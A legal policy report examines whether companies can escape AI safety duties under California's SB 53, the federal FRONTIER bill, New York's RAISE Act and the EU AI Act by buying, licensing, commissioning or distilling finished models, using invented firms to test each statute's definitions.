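# Can AI safety duties be avoided by buying a finished model? Anti-avoidance law and the drafting of AI rules

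## What it means to buy a finished model, and why the law may miss it

AI safety laws require the companies behind the most capable AI models to take precautions, such as publishing how they manage severe risks or reporting serious incidents to a public authority. Each law needs a trigger, the fact that brings a company under its duties. In California's SB 53, the trigger is training a sufficiently large model. In the EU AI Act, it is, roughly, putting a model on the market under one's own name.

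Training is a good trigger for legal duties as long as the company that trains a model also profits from it. But a finished model is a file that companies can sell. Suppose a large company would owe every duty in the statute if it trained a powerful model itself, but it buys one instead from a small lab or a foreign one. The buyer has trained nothing, and the lab may be too small to owe much or may be somewhere the statute does not apply. The model is as dangerous as before, but possibly nobody owes the duties the legislature had in mind.

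This problem also arises in older fields of law, where taxpayers, lenders and merging companies have long arranged for someone else to take the regulated step. Courts and legislatures have developed ways to counter this. In comparing them, this report uses "covered firm" for a company on which a given law places duties, and "uncovered producer" for a company that makes a model but owes no duties under that law, or only lighter ones.

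### Training, weights and compute thresholds

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) defines as the learned parameters that determine how a model processes information. Training sets the weights by repeatedly giving the model text, comparing its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Anyone with the resulting file and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download and run, which is what "open weights" means. Others keep it and sell access through an API, a connection that lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers.

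Training usually has at least two stages. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) explain in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that pre-training takes most of the computing and gives the model its general abilities, while fine-tuning uses less computing and specially prepared data to sharpen those abilities or direct them to a task. Both stages use the same underlying operations, so a company that buys a finished model can continue training it.

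Distillation is a different way of building on another company's work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes it in PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* as "training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one." The newcomer needs a large number of the stronger model's answers, but not its weights.

Legislators have mostly identified the most powerful models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The US laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a model belongs to a high-risk class from 10^25. These compute thresholds rest on scaling laws, the observation that a model's performance rises predictably with the computing, data and parameters that go into it. A count of operations is easy to state, and a developer knows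 the figure before anyone has tested the model. But it is a rough proxy for ability, because a developer can add ability in ways that take few operations, such as fine-tuning and distillation.

### Buyer, Maker and six deals

Buyer and Maker are two invented companies. Buyer has annual revenue of $20 billion, far above the level at which the US laws impose their heavier duties. Maker is a small lab with revenue of $40 million, far below that level, but it has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the US threshold. A company with low revenue can train a model of this size if investors pay for it. In a variant of the example, Maker's model took 0.8 × 10^26 operations, which is just below the US threshold but eight times the European one.

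Buyer can get the benefit of Maker's model in at least six ways.

| Deal | What Buyer pays for | Who holds the weights afterwards | Who chose the training | Who can change or withdraw the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | Maker itself | Maker, now Buyer's subsidiary | Maker, before the sale | Buyer, through its control of Maker |
| Weights purchase | The weights and the rights in them | Buyer, and Maker too if it keeps a copy | Maker | Buyer, for the copy it holds |
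| Commissioned training | A model made to Buyer's order | Buyer, on delivery | Buyer sets the aim and the budget; Maker runs the training | Buyer |
| Exclusive licence | The sole right to sell Maker's model, under Buyer's brand | Maker owns them; Buyer runs a copy | Maker | Maker, by updating the model or ending the licence; Buyer, by taking its product off sale |
| Output purchase | Answers from a model on Maker's servers | Maker | Maker | Maker; Buyer can only stop buying |
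| Purchase of outputs for distillation | Answers in bulk, on which Buyer trains its own model | Maker holds the original, Buyer the new model | Maker for the original, Buyer for the new model | Each company, for its own model |

Whoever holds the weights can test the model thoroughly, repair it, or damage it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from one powerful open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of computing. After a weights purchase, Maker can no longer vouch for how Buyer's copy behaves or recall it. A law that leaves all the duties on Maker makes it responsible for a risk that Buyer now controls. In an output purchase, Maker keeps the weights, and Buyer has only the model's answers to examine if it wants to investigate a fault.

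Buying a model is hardest to distinguish from making one when the buyer commissions the training. If Buyer sets the size of the training run, supplies the data and pays for the chips, Maker is the developer in little more than the sense that its staff carried out the run. Under a contract with the same title, Buyer might instead ask for "a good coding model by June" and leave the rest to Maker.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for up to about a tenfold reduction in training compute when a developer builds a model by reusing an existing one. If Buyer distilled Maker's model and achieved the full tenfold reduction, it could train a comparable model with 3 × 10^25 operations, less than a third of the US threshold. Buyer would then have trained a model with its own staff and machines, but not a frontier model. Tenfold is an upper bound, and Pistillo and Villalobos warn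 that their estimates draw on experiments that were not designed to measure such reductions. However, a reduction of a little over threefold would be enough to keep Buyer below the threshold.

### Why a producer is uncovered

Maker can escape the duties for three reasons. It may be under the company size limit, so that it owes light duties for a model over the threshold where Buyer would owe heavy ones. Its model may be below the threshold, as in the 0.8 × 10^26 variant. Or it may be established in a country where the law does not apply to it or where no regulator can enforce a penalty. A law can apply to a foreign company and still be hard to enforce. The EU AI Act applies to foreign providers who place models on the European market and requires them to appoint a representative in the EU, but if a lab ignores that requirement and has no assets in Europe, a regulator has little to seize.

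Whether a purchase avoids any duties depends on what Buyer would have owed if it had trained the same model itself. If Maker is small or out of reach, Buyer would have owed the full duties, so buying the model avoids them. The purchase avoids no duties if the model is below the threshold, because Buyer could have trained it without owing any.

That changes once Buyer continues training. To bring the variant model from 0.8 to 1.0 × 10^26 operations, Buyer must add 0.2 × 10^26, a quarter of the original run. Whether the result is a frontier model depends on whether the law adds the two companies' computing together. Pistillo and Villalobos, writing about a US executive order since revoked, proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they found that fine-tuning at about that level (14.4%) raised performance by a statistically significant 2% or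 so. Under their rule, Buyer's additional training counts and the model crosses the threshold. If the law ignores fine-tuning, neither company has trained a frontier model, even though their combined computing crosses the threshold.

Buying from a covered producer raises a smaller problem than buying from an uncovered one, which may have no duties to pass on. If Maker also had revenue of $20 billion, it would have owed the full duties when it trained the model, and selling the model would not undo the tests it had run or the documents it had published. The handover would still raise questions, chiefly who reports an incident on Buyer's servers, but a legislator would only need to say when Maker's duties pass to someone else.

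### The market in finished models

Companies already trade in finished models. Cursor, a programming tool from the San Francisco company Anysphere, runs on a model called Composer 2, released in March 2026. Anysphere did not name the underlying model at launch, and confirmed its origin only after an outside developer spotted an identifier in the software's traffic. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) identifies it as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The team chose it after comparing candidate base models on coding knowledge and running cost. The team then continued the pre-training on data that was mostly code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and training rewards successful attempts.

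This is close to buying a model's weights and then training them a good deal further. SpaceX then completed its acquisition of Cursor in August (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*). Moonshot made the base model, Anysphere trained it further, and SpaceX now owns the business that sells it. A law that places its duties on "the developer" has to define which of the three that is.

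Sometimes a company adapts a model without buying it. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a US provider's servers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of the House committees' findings, one assistant built this way handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, and neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. The committees say such a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products." A rule that depends on inspecting a contract may miss these models, because nobody has to sign one.

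Apple's arrangement with Google is larger and harder to classify. In a joint statement with Apple in January, Google (2026) announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology." In June Apple introduced five models, "custom-built in collaboration with Google", which it offers under its own name. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reports a fuller account from Apple's executives. They said that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its own customers, and that it had trained four of the five on proprietary data and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models." For those four, the deal looks like a purchase of outputs for distillation. The fifth and most capable runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, and it is unclear from the public statements what part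 Google played in its training. The phrase "based on" would fit a licence, a commission or a distillation equally well. Whichever it was, Apple bought from a producer that is very likely covered, because Google is of the size these laws aim at.

A company that uses an open-weight model gives up little ability. For each leading open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Both measures leave out the labs' stronger unreleased models, so the distance to the true frontier is greater. But released models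 are the ones that matter to a company choosing a base model today, and the strongest with open weights comes from a Beijing lab that an American regulator would struggle to reach.

### Avoidance and evasion

Evasion is breaking the law and hiding it, while avoidance is openly arranging things, within the words of the law, so that the duty never arises. It is evasion if Maker tells a regulator that its training run took 0.8 × 10^26 operations when it took 3 × 10^26, or if a contract is backdated to make a commissioned model look like Maker's own idea. It is avoidance if Buyer's lawyers see that only training triggers the heavy duties and advise Buyer to cancel its own training run and buy Maker's model. Evasion calls for inspectors and penalties, but avoidance is harder to draft against because every document in the file may be true.

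In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) use an older word, "avoision", for conduct that falls between the two. It complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent, and makes more economic sense for the company than full compliance. For example, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to get similar crops that were not technically "genetically modified".

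Buyer's purchase from Maker easily passes the first two tests but is less certain to pass the economic test. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the EU AI Act costs up to €400,000 for some systems and models. Buyer earns that in about ten minutes, so saving it would be an odd reason to redesign a major deal. Delay, compulsory disclosure and exposure to lawsuits might matter more, but nobody has estimated their effects well.

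The reported deals have ordinary explanations. The House committees, which were concerned about dependence on China rather than the reach of safety law, found that American companies were turning to Chinese models for their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance. Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing those models out, citing geopolitical risk. No public evidence shows that Anysphere, Airbnb, DoorDash or Apple chose its arrangement to avoid a safety law. A rule that applies only when a company intended to escape a duty would probably not cover any of the four, while a rule based only on a deal's effect could cover companies that never considered the statute.

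## California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER bill: duties on whoever trained the model

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm DLA Piper, in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. Training a model triggers the law's duties, so how much a buyer of a finished model can avoid depends on a few definitions, and sometimes on a single verb in them.

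### What SB 53 requires, and of whom

In the definitions reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, the threshold of 10^26 operations applies to foundation models, which are AI models that have broad training data and general outputs and can be adapted to many tasks. A frontier developer is "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of computing to train it. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is under its control or shares a controlling owner with it, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries".

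The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists the duties of each class of developer. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report need only give the developer's website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

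A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Its transparency reports must summarise its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. About every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million in an earlier version of the bill to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

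So Maker, with revenue of $40 million, has to provide little more than contact details, a release date and incident reports. If Buyer had trained the same model, it would have needed a framework and risk assessments.

A company deploys a frontier model when it lets a "third party" use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate that model. Selling the weights therefore normally counts as deployment, but running the model privately does not.

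### The six deals under SB 53

The table assumes that Buyer has never trained a frontier model and that Maker's model took 3 × 10^26 operations.

| Deal | Is Buyer a frontier developer? | Does anyone owe the heavier duties? |
|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | No | Maker, because Buyer's revenue now counts |
| Weights purchase | No | Nobody, unless the price lifts Maker above $500 million |
| Commissioned training | Unclear | Buyer, if it is a frontier developer |
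| Exclusive licence | No | Nobody, unless the fees lift Maker above $500 million or the licence gives Buyer control of Maker |
| Output purchase | No | Nobody, unless the fees lift Maker above $500 million |
| Purchase of outputs for distillation | No, if its own run takes 3 × 10^25 operations | Nobody, with the same exception for fees |

If Buyer buys Maker's shares, the full duties apply to Maker. Maker is a frontier developer whoever owns it, and once Buyer controls it, the two companies are affiliates with combined revenue about forty times the limit. The affiliate rule only adds up revenue and does not make a parent company a developer. Suppose Maker then assigns the weights to another of Buyer's subsidiaries, which has not trained any model, and that subsidiary sells the model to the public. Maker is still a large frontier developer, but it may no longer have a model to deploy, and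 the definitions leave open whether a sister company is a "third party".

The timing is also uncertain, because the revenue test looks back to the previous calendar year. If Buyer acquires Maker in March 2027, Maker becomes large immediately if the test counts the 2026 revenue of its current affiliates, but not until 2028 if the test counts only the companies that were its affiliates in 2026. The first reading seems more natural.

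If Buyer takes only the weights, Maker remains a small frontier developer and must publish its short report when it hands them over. The exception for development may remove even that duty if Buyer wants the weights mainly to develop the model further. Buyer can then sell the model to millions of people without a framework, a risk assessment or a duty to report incidents. Maker must still report incidents involving "its frontier models", but a model it has sold may not count as one of them. Its 15 days to report also start only when it discovers the incident, and it may never hear of one that happens on Buyer's servers.

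A high enough sale price could make Maker a large developer. The definitions do not specify what counts as gross revenue, but if the sale price counts, any price above $460 million would put Maker over the limit and subject it to the heavier duties in the following calendar year. It would then have to write a framework for its frontier models, even though the most important one now runs on someone else's machines.

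Commissioned training is the hardest of the six to classify. In ordinary English, a company that orders and funds a training run has arguably initiated it. If that were enough, the definition would probably cover Buyer, and Buyer's revenue would make it a large frontier developer. But the person must also have used, or intend to use, the computing, and if Maker does the work on chips that Maker rents, the obvious user is Maker. A court might accept that Buyer used the chips through its contractor, especially if Buyer fixed the number of operations and rented the chips in its own name. This would be much harder to argue if Buyer had asked only for "a good coding model by June", because Buyer might not know how many operations the job would take and so could hardly intend to use 10^26 of them.

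The words "initiated the training of" may have been meant to cover a developer whose training run is still under way and has not yet reached the threshold, rather than a customer who commissions a model. They pair naturally with "intends to use", as "has trained" does with "has used". This reading would explain why the definition mentions intention, and most customers who commission models would fall outside it. The EU AI Act, by contrast, expressly covers a company that has a model developed for it.

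Under an exclusive licence, Maker deploys the model to Buyer and owes the short report. Buyer owes nothing, even if it sells the model under its own brand. The definitions do not explain "control", so Buyer's lawyers would have to watch how much say the licence gives Buyer over Maker. If Buyer is Maker's only customer and can veto its business decisions, a regulator could argue that the two are affiliates, which would make Maker large.

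An output purchase also leaves Maker with light duties, but Maker can carry them out more easily because the model stays on its servers. If Buyer distils the outputs using a tenth of Maker's computing, Buyer's new model stays below the threshold unless Maker's operations count towards the total. They do not obviously count, because Buyer has trained a separate model rather than modifying Maker's.

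### A Buyer that has trained a frontier model before

Suppose instead that Buyer trained a frontier model in 2025 and retired it a year later. The phrase "has trained" has no time limit, so Buyer is still a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. It then buys Maker's weights and puts the model on sale. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys "a new frontier model", and those words aren't limited to models it trained. On a plain reading, Buyer must publish the long report, with its risk assessments. Its framework must also cover its own frontier models, which should include one it has bought outright. The case for covering a licensed model is weaker, and it is weaker still if the model stays on Maker's servers.

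This is a status-based duty, so it depends on what the company has done, regardless of which model it is selling now. A model-based duty would fall on the company responsible for the particular model.

Buyer has some arguments against the plain reading. The bill's digest, carried on CalMatters' legislative site, describes the act as concerned with the safety of foundation models that a frontier developer has developed. If Maker has already released the model, it may no longer be "new" when Buyer sells it. The plain reading would also burden a cloud company that once trained a frontier model with a report on each of the other companies' models it rents out. These objections are reasonable for a model already on the market, but weaker if Maker sold the weights privately and Buyer is the first to offer the model to the public.

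If the plain reading is right, a company's duties depend more on its past than on the risk it now creates. Two companies with $20 billion each in revenue could buy the same weights on the same day and sell the same product. Only a company that had once trained a frontier model, even one now obsolete, would have to produce a framework and risk assessments.

Buyer can probably avoid these duties even if it has trained a frontier model before. Each company in a group is a separate legal person, so Buyer could buy the model through a subsidiary that has never trained one. The subsidiary would be Buyer's affiliate, but affiliates matter only in deciding whether an existing frontier developer is large.

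### Whose compute counts after fine-tuning

Many companies will train an acquired model further, as Anysphere did with Kimi K2.5. SB 53's count of operations includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting its training into two runs of 0.6 × 10^26 operations. The rule is harder to apply when two companies share the training.

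Suppose Buyer adds 0.2 × 10^26 operations to Maker's 3 × 10^26. The result is a frontier model on any count, and fine-tuning is a kind of training, so Buyer has arguably trained a frontier model. Whether this makes Buyer a frontier developer depends on how much computing it "has used". If only Buyer's own computing counts, it has used a fifth of the threshold. If Maker's computing counts too, the total is 3.2 × 10^26 and Buyer is a large frontier developer.

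The text gives some support to the cumulative count, because the condition refers back to the definition of a frontier model, which includes the original run. But under that count, a student who slightly adjusted an open-weight frontier model on a rented chip would also become a frontier developer. The legislators are unlikely to have wanted that, given how much they narrowed the bill. The personal count fits the words "the person has used" better. Under that count, Buyer would become a frontier developer only if it added at least 10^26 operations of its own, a third of Maker's original run.

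Counting each company's operations separately has a strange result in the variant where Maker's model took 0.8 × 10^26 operations. If Buyer adds 0.3 × 10^26, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes this a frontier model, assuming the two companies' operations count together. But neither company has used 10^26 operations itself, so the model has no frontier developer and nobody owes the duties.

A rule like the one Pistillo and Villalobos proposed, which counts fine-tuning that uses more than 15% of the original compute, would not solve this by itself. It would settle that Buyer's operations count towards the model's total compute, but not who is responsible for that total. Buyer may not know the total if the original developer never published how much compute it used.

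### The FRONTIER Act's different definitions

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the federal *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. It shares California's threshold of 10^26 operations and the phrase "trained, or initiated the training of", but its other definitions lead to quite different results for Buyer and Maker.

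Under the bill, a frontier developer is large if, over the preceding 36 months, it and its affiliates together had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI-related development. Counting spending helps the bill cover small labs with rich investors. If Maker earned $40 million in each of the three years, its total of $120 million would meet the revenue test. If it had also spent $1 billion on AI development, it would itself owe the heavier duties, including a framework and a yearly outside audit.

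Buyer has plenty of revenue, but it may have spent little on AI development because it buys finished models. What it pays to commission a model should count towards the $1 billion, since the bill includes amounts paid that are "attributable to" training. It is less clear whether the price of finished weights would count.

The bill also omits the condition that the developer itself must have used the computing power. Its test is whether an entity trained a frontier model, or initiated its training, "using a quantity of computing power that meets" the threshold. Commissioned training fits this wording more easily, even if it runs on Maker's chips. So does the variant in which Buyer adds 0.3 × 10^26 operations to Maker's 0.8 × 10^26, because Buyer has now trained a model whose total is above the threshold. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives some support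 for counting cumulatively, since it adds the computing power used in the original run and in later substantial modification without mentioning who carried out either.

The drawback is that the student with the rented chip may become a frontier developer too, with 72 hours to report an incident. Buyer would also have a reason not to modify a bought model, because even a week of additional safety training might make Buyer a frontier developer, while using the unmodified weights would not.

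The FRONTIER bill's definition of an affiliate looks like a drafting mistake. SB 53 covers control "directly or indirectly", but the bill covers only control through an intermediary. If Buyer bought Maker's shares through a holding company, the two would be affiliates under the bill. If Buyer bought the shares directly, they would not be affiliates on the literal wording, and Maker's size would depend on its own revenue and spending. Buyer's lawyers would certainly notice this gap, though a court might read the definition more sensibly.

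Most of the bill's duties apply model by model. When a company deploys a new frontier model, "the frontier developer of such model" must publish the transparency report, so a Buyer that trained a different model in 2025 would owe no report on Maker's model. The main exception is registration. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" any frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. This seems to cover models it has bought. The developer must renew the statement every year, and sooner if ownership of a frontier model changes hands.

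The renewal rule is the closest the bill comes to a transfer clause, a provision on who owes the duties after a model changes hands. But the statement only has to list the developer's names, offices, major owners and contact people, so a renewed statement need not identify the model or its buyer. If Maker is too small to count as a large developer and Buyer has never trained a frontier model, neither has to file a statement.

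The bill does pass duties on when auditors subcontract their work. Developers in its top tier, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months, must hire a licensed organisation to assess their safety measures. If that organisation subcontracts part of the work, the subcontractor "shall stand in the place of" it and owes the same duties for that part, while the licensed organisation remains responsible for the whole. The bill has no such rule for a company that takes over a frontier model.

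The FRONTIER bill's emergency powers go further. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would bind the developer's affiliates, successors and assigns. An assign is someone to whom the developer has transferred its rights, which probably includes a buyer of the weights. The order would still apply to the model after fine-tuning, compression or merging, and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so Buyer could not escape an order against Maker by distilling the model afterwards. But the Secretary would first have to find that a frontier developer's own development, deployment or internal use creates the risk. If the risk came only from Buyer's use, and Buyer was not a frontier developer, the Secretary might have no basis for an order.

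Two other provisions would make the gaps harder to close. The regulator could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with a third of the computing, those models would stay outside the bill until Congress acted. The bill would also block new state duties on AI developers in areas such as risk disclosure and incident reporting, and for that purpose it defines a developer to include a company that merely "owns" a model. It might therefore stop a state from making Buyer publish a risk report on its purchased model, even though Buyer would not be a frontier developer with duties under the federal bill.

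### Where the bills and laws stand in December 2026

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced and lists no later action. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two other AI safety bills.

Trahan has since produced a revised FRONTIER Act. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, Obernolte has not formally joined it, and it would leave stronger state laws in place. They count two serious rival bills, which would also leave those laws in place. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A duty tied to release could cover a buyer that trained nothing,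 depending on who has to apply for approval. H.R. 9925 itself will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

In September 2026, California also passed SB 813 and AB 1405, which Lau and colleagues describe as creating state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Neither law changes who counts as a frontier developer under SB 53.

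Changing that definition would take another statute. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power. Each year, the California Department of Technology must instead recommend any changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its first report is due by January 1, 2027.

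## New York's RAISE Act: transfer and distillation clauses written, then dropped

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027, which is also the deadline for California's first review of its own definitions. The legislature passed the Act in June 2025, then rewrote it in 2026 to follow California's SB 53. The rewrite dropped two provisions that SB 53 lacks. A transfer clause would have moved a developer's duties to anyone who bought its model outright. A distillation clause would have widened the definition of a frontier model to include some smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs.

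### Spending instead of revenue

The June text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A large developer was a person who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. Compute cost covered only the final training run, priced at average US cloud rates, and excluded failed runs and experiments.

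Coverage did not depend on revenue. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of 10^26 operations at around $100 million in 2024, so suppose that Maker's run of 3 × 10^26 cost $200 million. Maker earns only $40 million a year, but it would have owed every duty in the bill. It would have had to publish a safety protocol, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Maker would have been a covered firm with duties to pass on, which it is not under SB 53.

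### Testing the transfer clause

The transfer clause was one sentence in the definition of a large developer. If a person transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights, the recipient counted as the large developer and owed the duties from then on. If Buyer bought Maker's weights on these terms, it would have needed its own safety protocol before deploying the model. Running the model privately would have counted as deploying it, because the bill defined "deploy" to include using a frontier model.

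Suppose Maker keeps one right, such as a free licence to run a copy for its own research. Read literally, the clause no longer applies, so Buyer has no duties and Maker is still the large developer. Buyer would readily agree to that licence, and Maker would remain liable on paper for Buyer's copy, which it could no longer test or repair.

An exclusive licence has the same result. Even if Buyer had the sole right to sell the model under its own brand indefinitely, the duties would stay with Maker, because Maker would still own the model. A company that downloads open weights would not have become the large developer either, since a developer that publishes weights under a licence keeps its own rights in them.

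The June text was less clear about commissioned training. It covered a person who "has trained" a frontier model and had no equivalent of California's "initiated the training of". If Maker built the model and then assigned every right to Buyer, the transfer clause would have made Buyer the large developer. But suppose Buyer rented the chips itself, under a contract that gave it ownership of the weights from the start. Maker would then have trained the model without paying for the computing, and Buyer would have paid for the computing but arguably not trained anything, so neither company would have met both halves of the definition. The attorney general's best answer would have been that the two companies together were a "person", which the bill defined to include a "group of persons acting in concert".

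Few sellers would have been free of duties themselves, because anyone who trained a model costing over $100 million was normally a large developer. Universities were the main exception, since the bill exempted their academic research. The transfer clause came straight after that exemption, and Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* presents it as a limit on the exemption. The blogger Zvi's *RTFB* reads the clause as covering anyone who buys full rights, which fits the clause's words "a person" better. On both readings, a company that bought a university's frontier model would have owed the full duties, although the university owed none.

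The clause also had no size test for the buyer, so a five-person start-up would have become a large developer by acquiring all the rights in a frontier model.

The seller would have remained liable for its past breaches, because the recipient owed the duties only "after such transfer" and nothing in the bill released the seller from earlier violations. If Maker had failed to publish a protocol in March and sold the model in June, the attorney general could still have sued Maker. But if Maker had by then paid the proceeds to its shareholders and dissolved, there might have been nothing left to collect. The bill also did not require Maker to hand over its test records, so a careful buyer would have had to ask for them in the contract.

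An earlier draft of the RAISE Act, printed by the New York State Senate in March 2025, required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had "purposely and unreasonably" arranged their structure to limit liability and that structure obstructed the recovery of penalties. The draft also voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers in return for access. Both provisions were still in the Senate's next print, but not in the version that passed. They would have helped against a group that put its model in a subsidiary with no money, but would have done little about Buyer and Maker, which are not affiliates. Making other companies pay a penalty also doesn't help if nobody owed the duty in the first place.

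### Distillation as a route around the threshold

In distillation, a "student" model trains on answers from a "teacher" model. The teacher's developer has already extracted the skill from raw data, so the student can learn it from fewer and cleaner examples. Pistillo and Villalobos discuss distillation together with two related techniques from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, trained agents demonstrate a task to a student that may later outperform them. In reincarnation, a developer builds a new agent on an old one's training instead of starting from scratch.

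The savings vary widely. In one experiment, a kickstarted agent matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. Reincarnation took 10 to 15 times less computing to match an earlier agent, but only two to five times less to surpass it. Among language models, Orca learned from the answers of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and took about a tenth of ChatGPT's computing. In another comparison, the best distilled models matched the performance of ordinary ones with 60% less computing.

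With a 60% saving, Buyer's student takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations and Buyer becomes a frontier developer, whereas a tenfold saving keeps the student far below the US threshold. The tenfold figure comes partly from the students being much smaller than their teachers, and a student a tenth of the size isn't necessarily as capable. The 60% figure compares models of equal performance, so it may be the better guide for a company that wants a real substitute for Maker's model.

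Pistillo and Villalobos also describe an "incognito" teacher: a developer trains a model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a distilled student below the threshold. They note that the scheme's success depends on how well regulators verify reports of computing and whether they look for unreleased models. Under SB 53 and the rewritten RAISE Act, training the teacher is enough to make a company a frontier developer, so the route works better with two companies. One company, Maker, trains the teacher and keeps it private, and another, Buyer, pays for its answers. If Buyer sends its prompts through an API, Maker has probably deployed the model and owes the short transparency report. If Maker runs the prompts itself and delivers a file of answers, it has arguably never made the model available and so does not owe the report.

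Large companies already build products from the outputs of a partner's models, as Apple did with Google's Gemini models. Google is big enough that its teacher model was probably subject to safety duties, but an undisclosed teacher model from a small lab might not be.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend regulating a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, whether or not anyone has released the teacher. Their tenfold allowance for reuse would also lower the threshold for distilled models to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. Either approach would cover Buyer's student. The first works only if Buyer can find out Maker's compute total. The second requires only Buyer's own total, but it would also cover students of quite weak teachers. Both work only if the regulator can find out that Buyer used distillation.

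Under New York's distillation clause, a distilled model counted as a frontier model if its teacher had met both the 10^26 and the $100 million tests and the student's own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The first two prints had no $5 million floor. The floor excludes cases like one described in a comment on LessWrong's copy of Zvi's post, in which an intern at a hedge fund spends a couple of hundred dollars distilling a large open-weight model. In June 2025 Zvi passed on an estimate from OpenAI's o3-pro model that probably no existing distillation was both costly enough and capable enough to qualify.

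The clause was also narrower than it looked. It defined distillation as a supervised learning technique that produces a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A student model the same size as its teacher would have fallen outside the definition, and perhaps so would one trained mainly by reinforcement learning, with the teacher grading its attempts. What a developer paid for the teacher's answers didn't count towards the $5 million either, because only the cost of computing for the final training run did.

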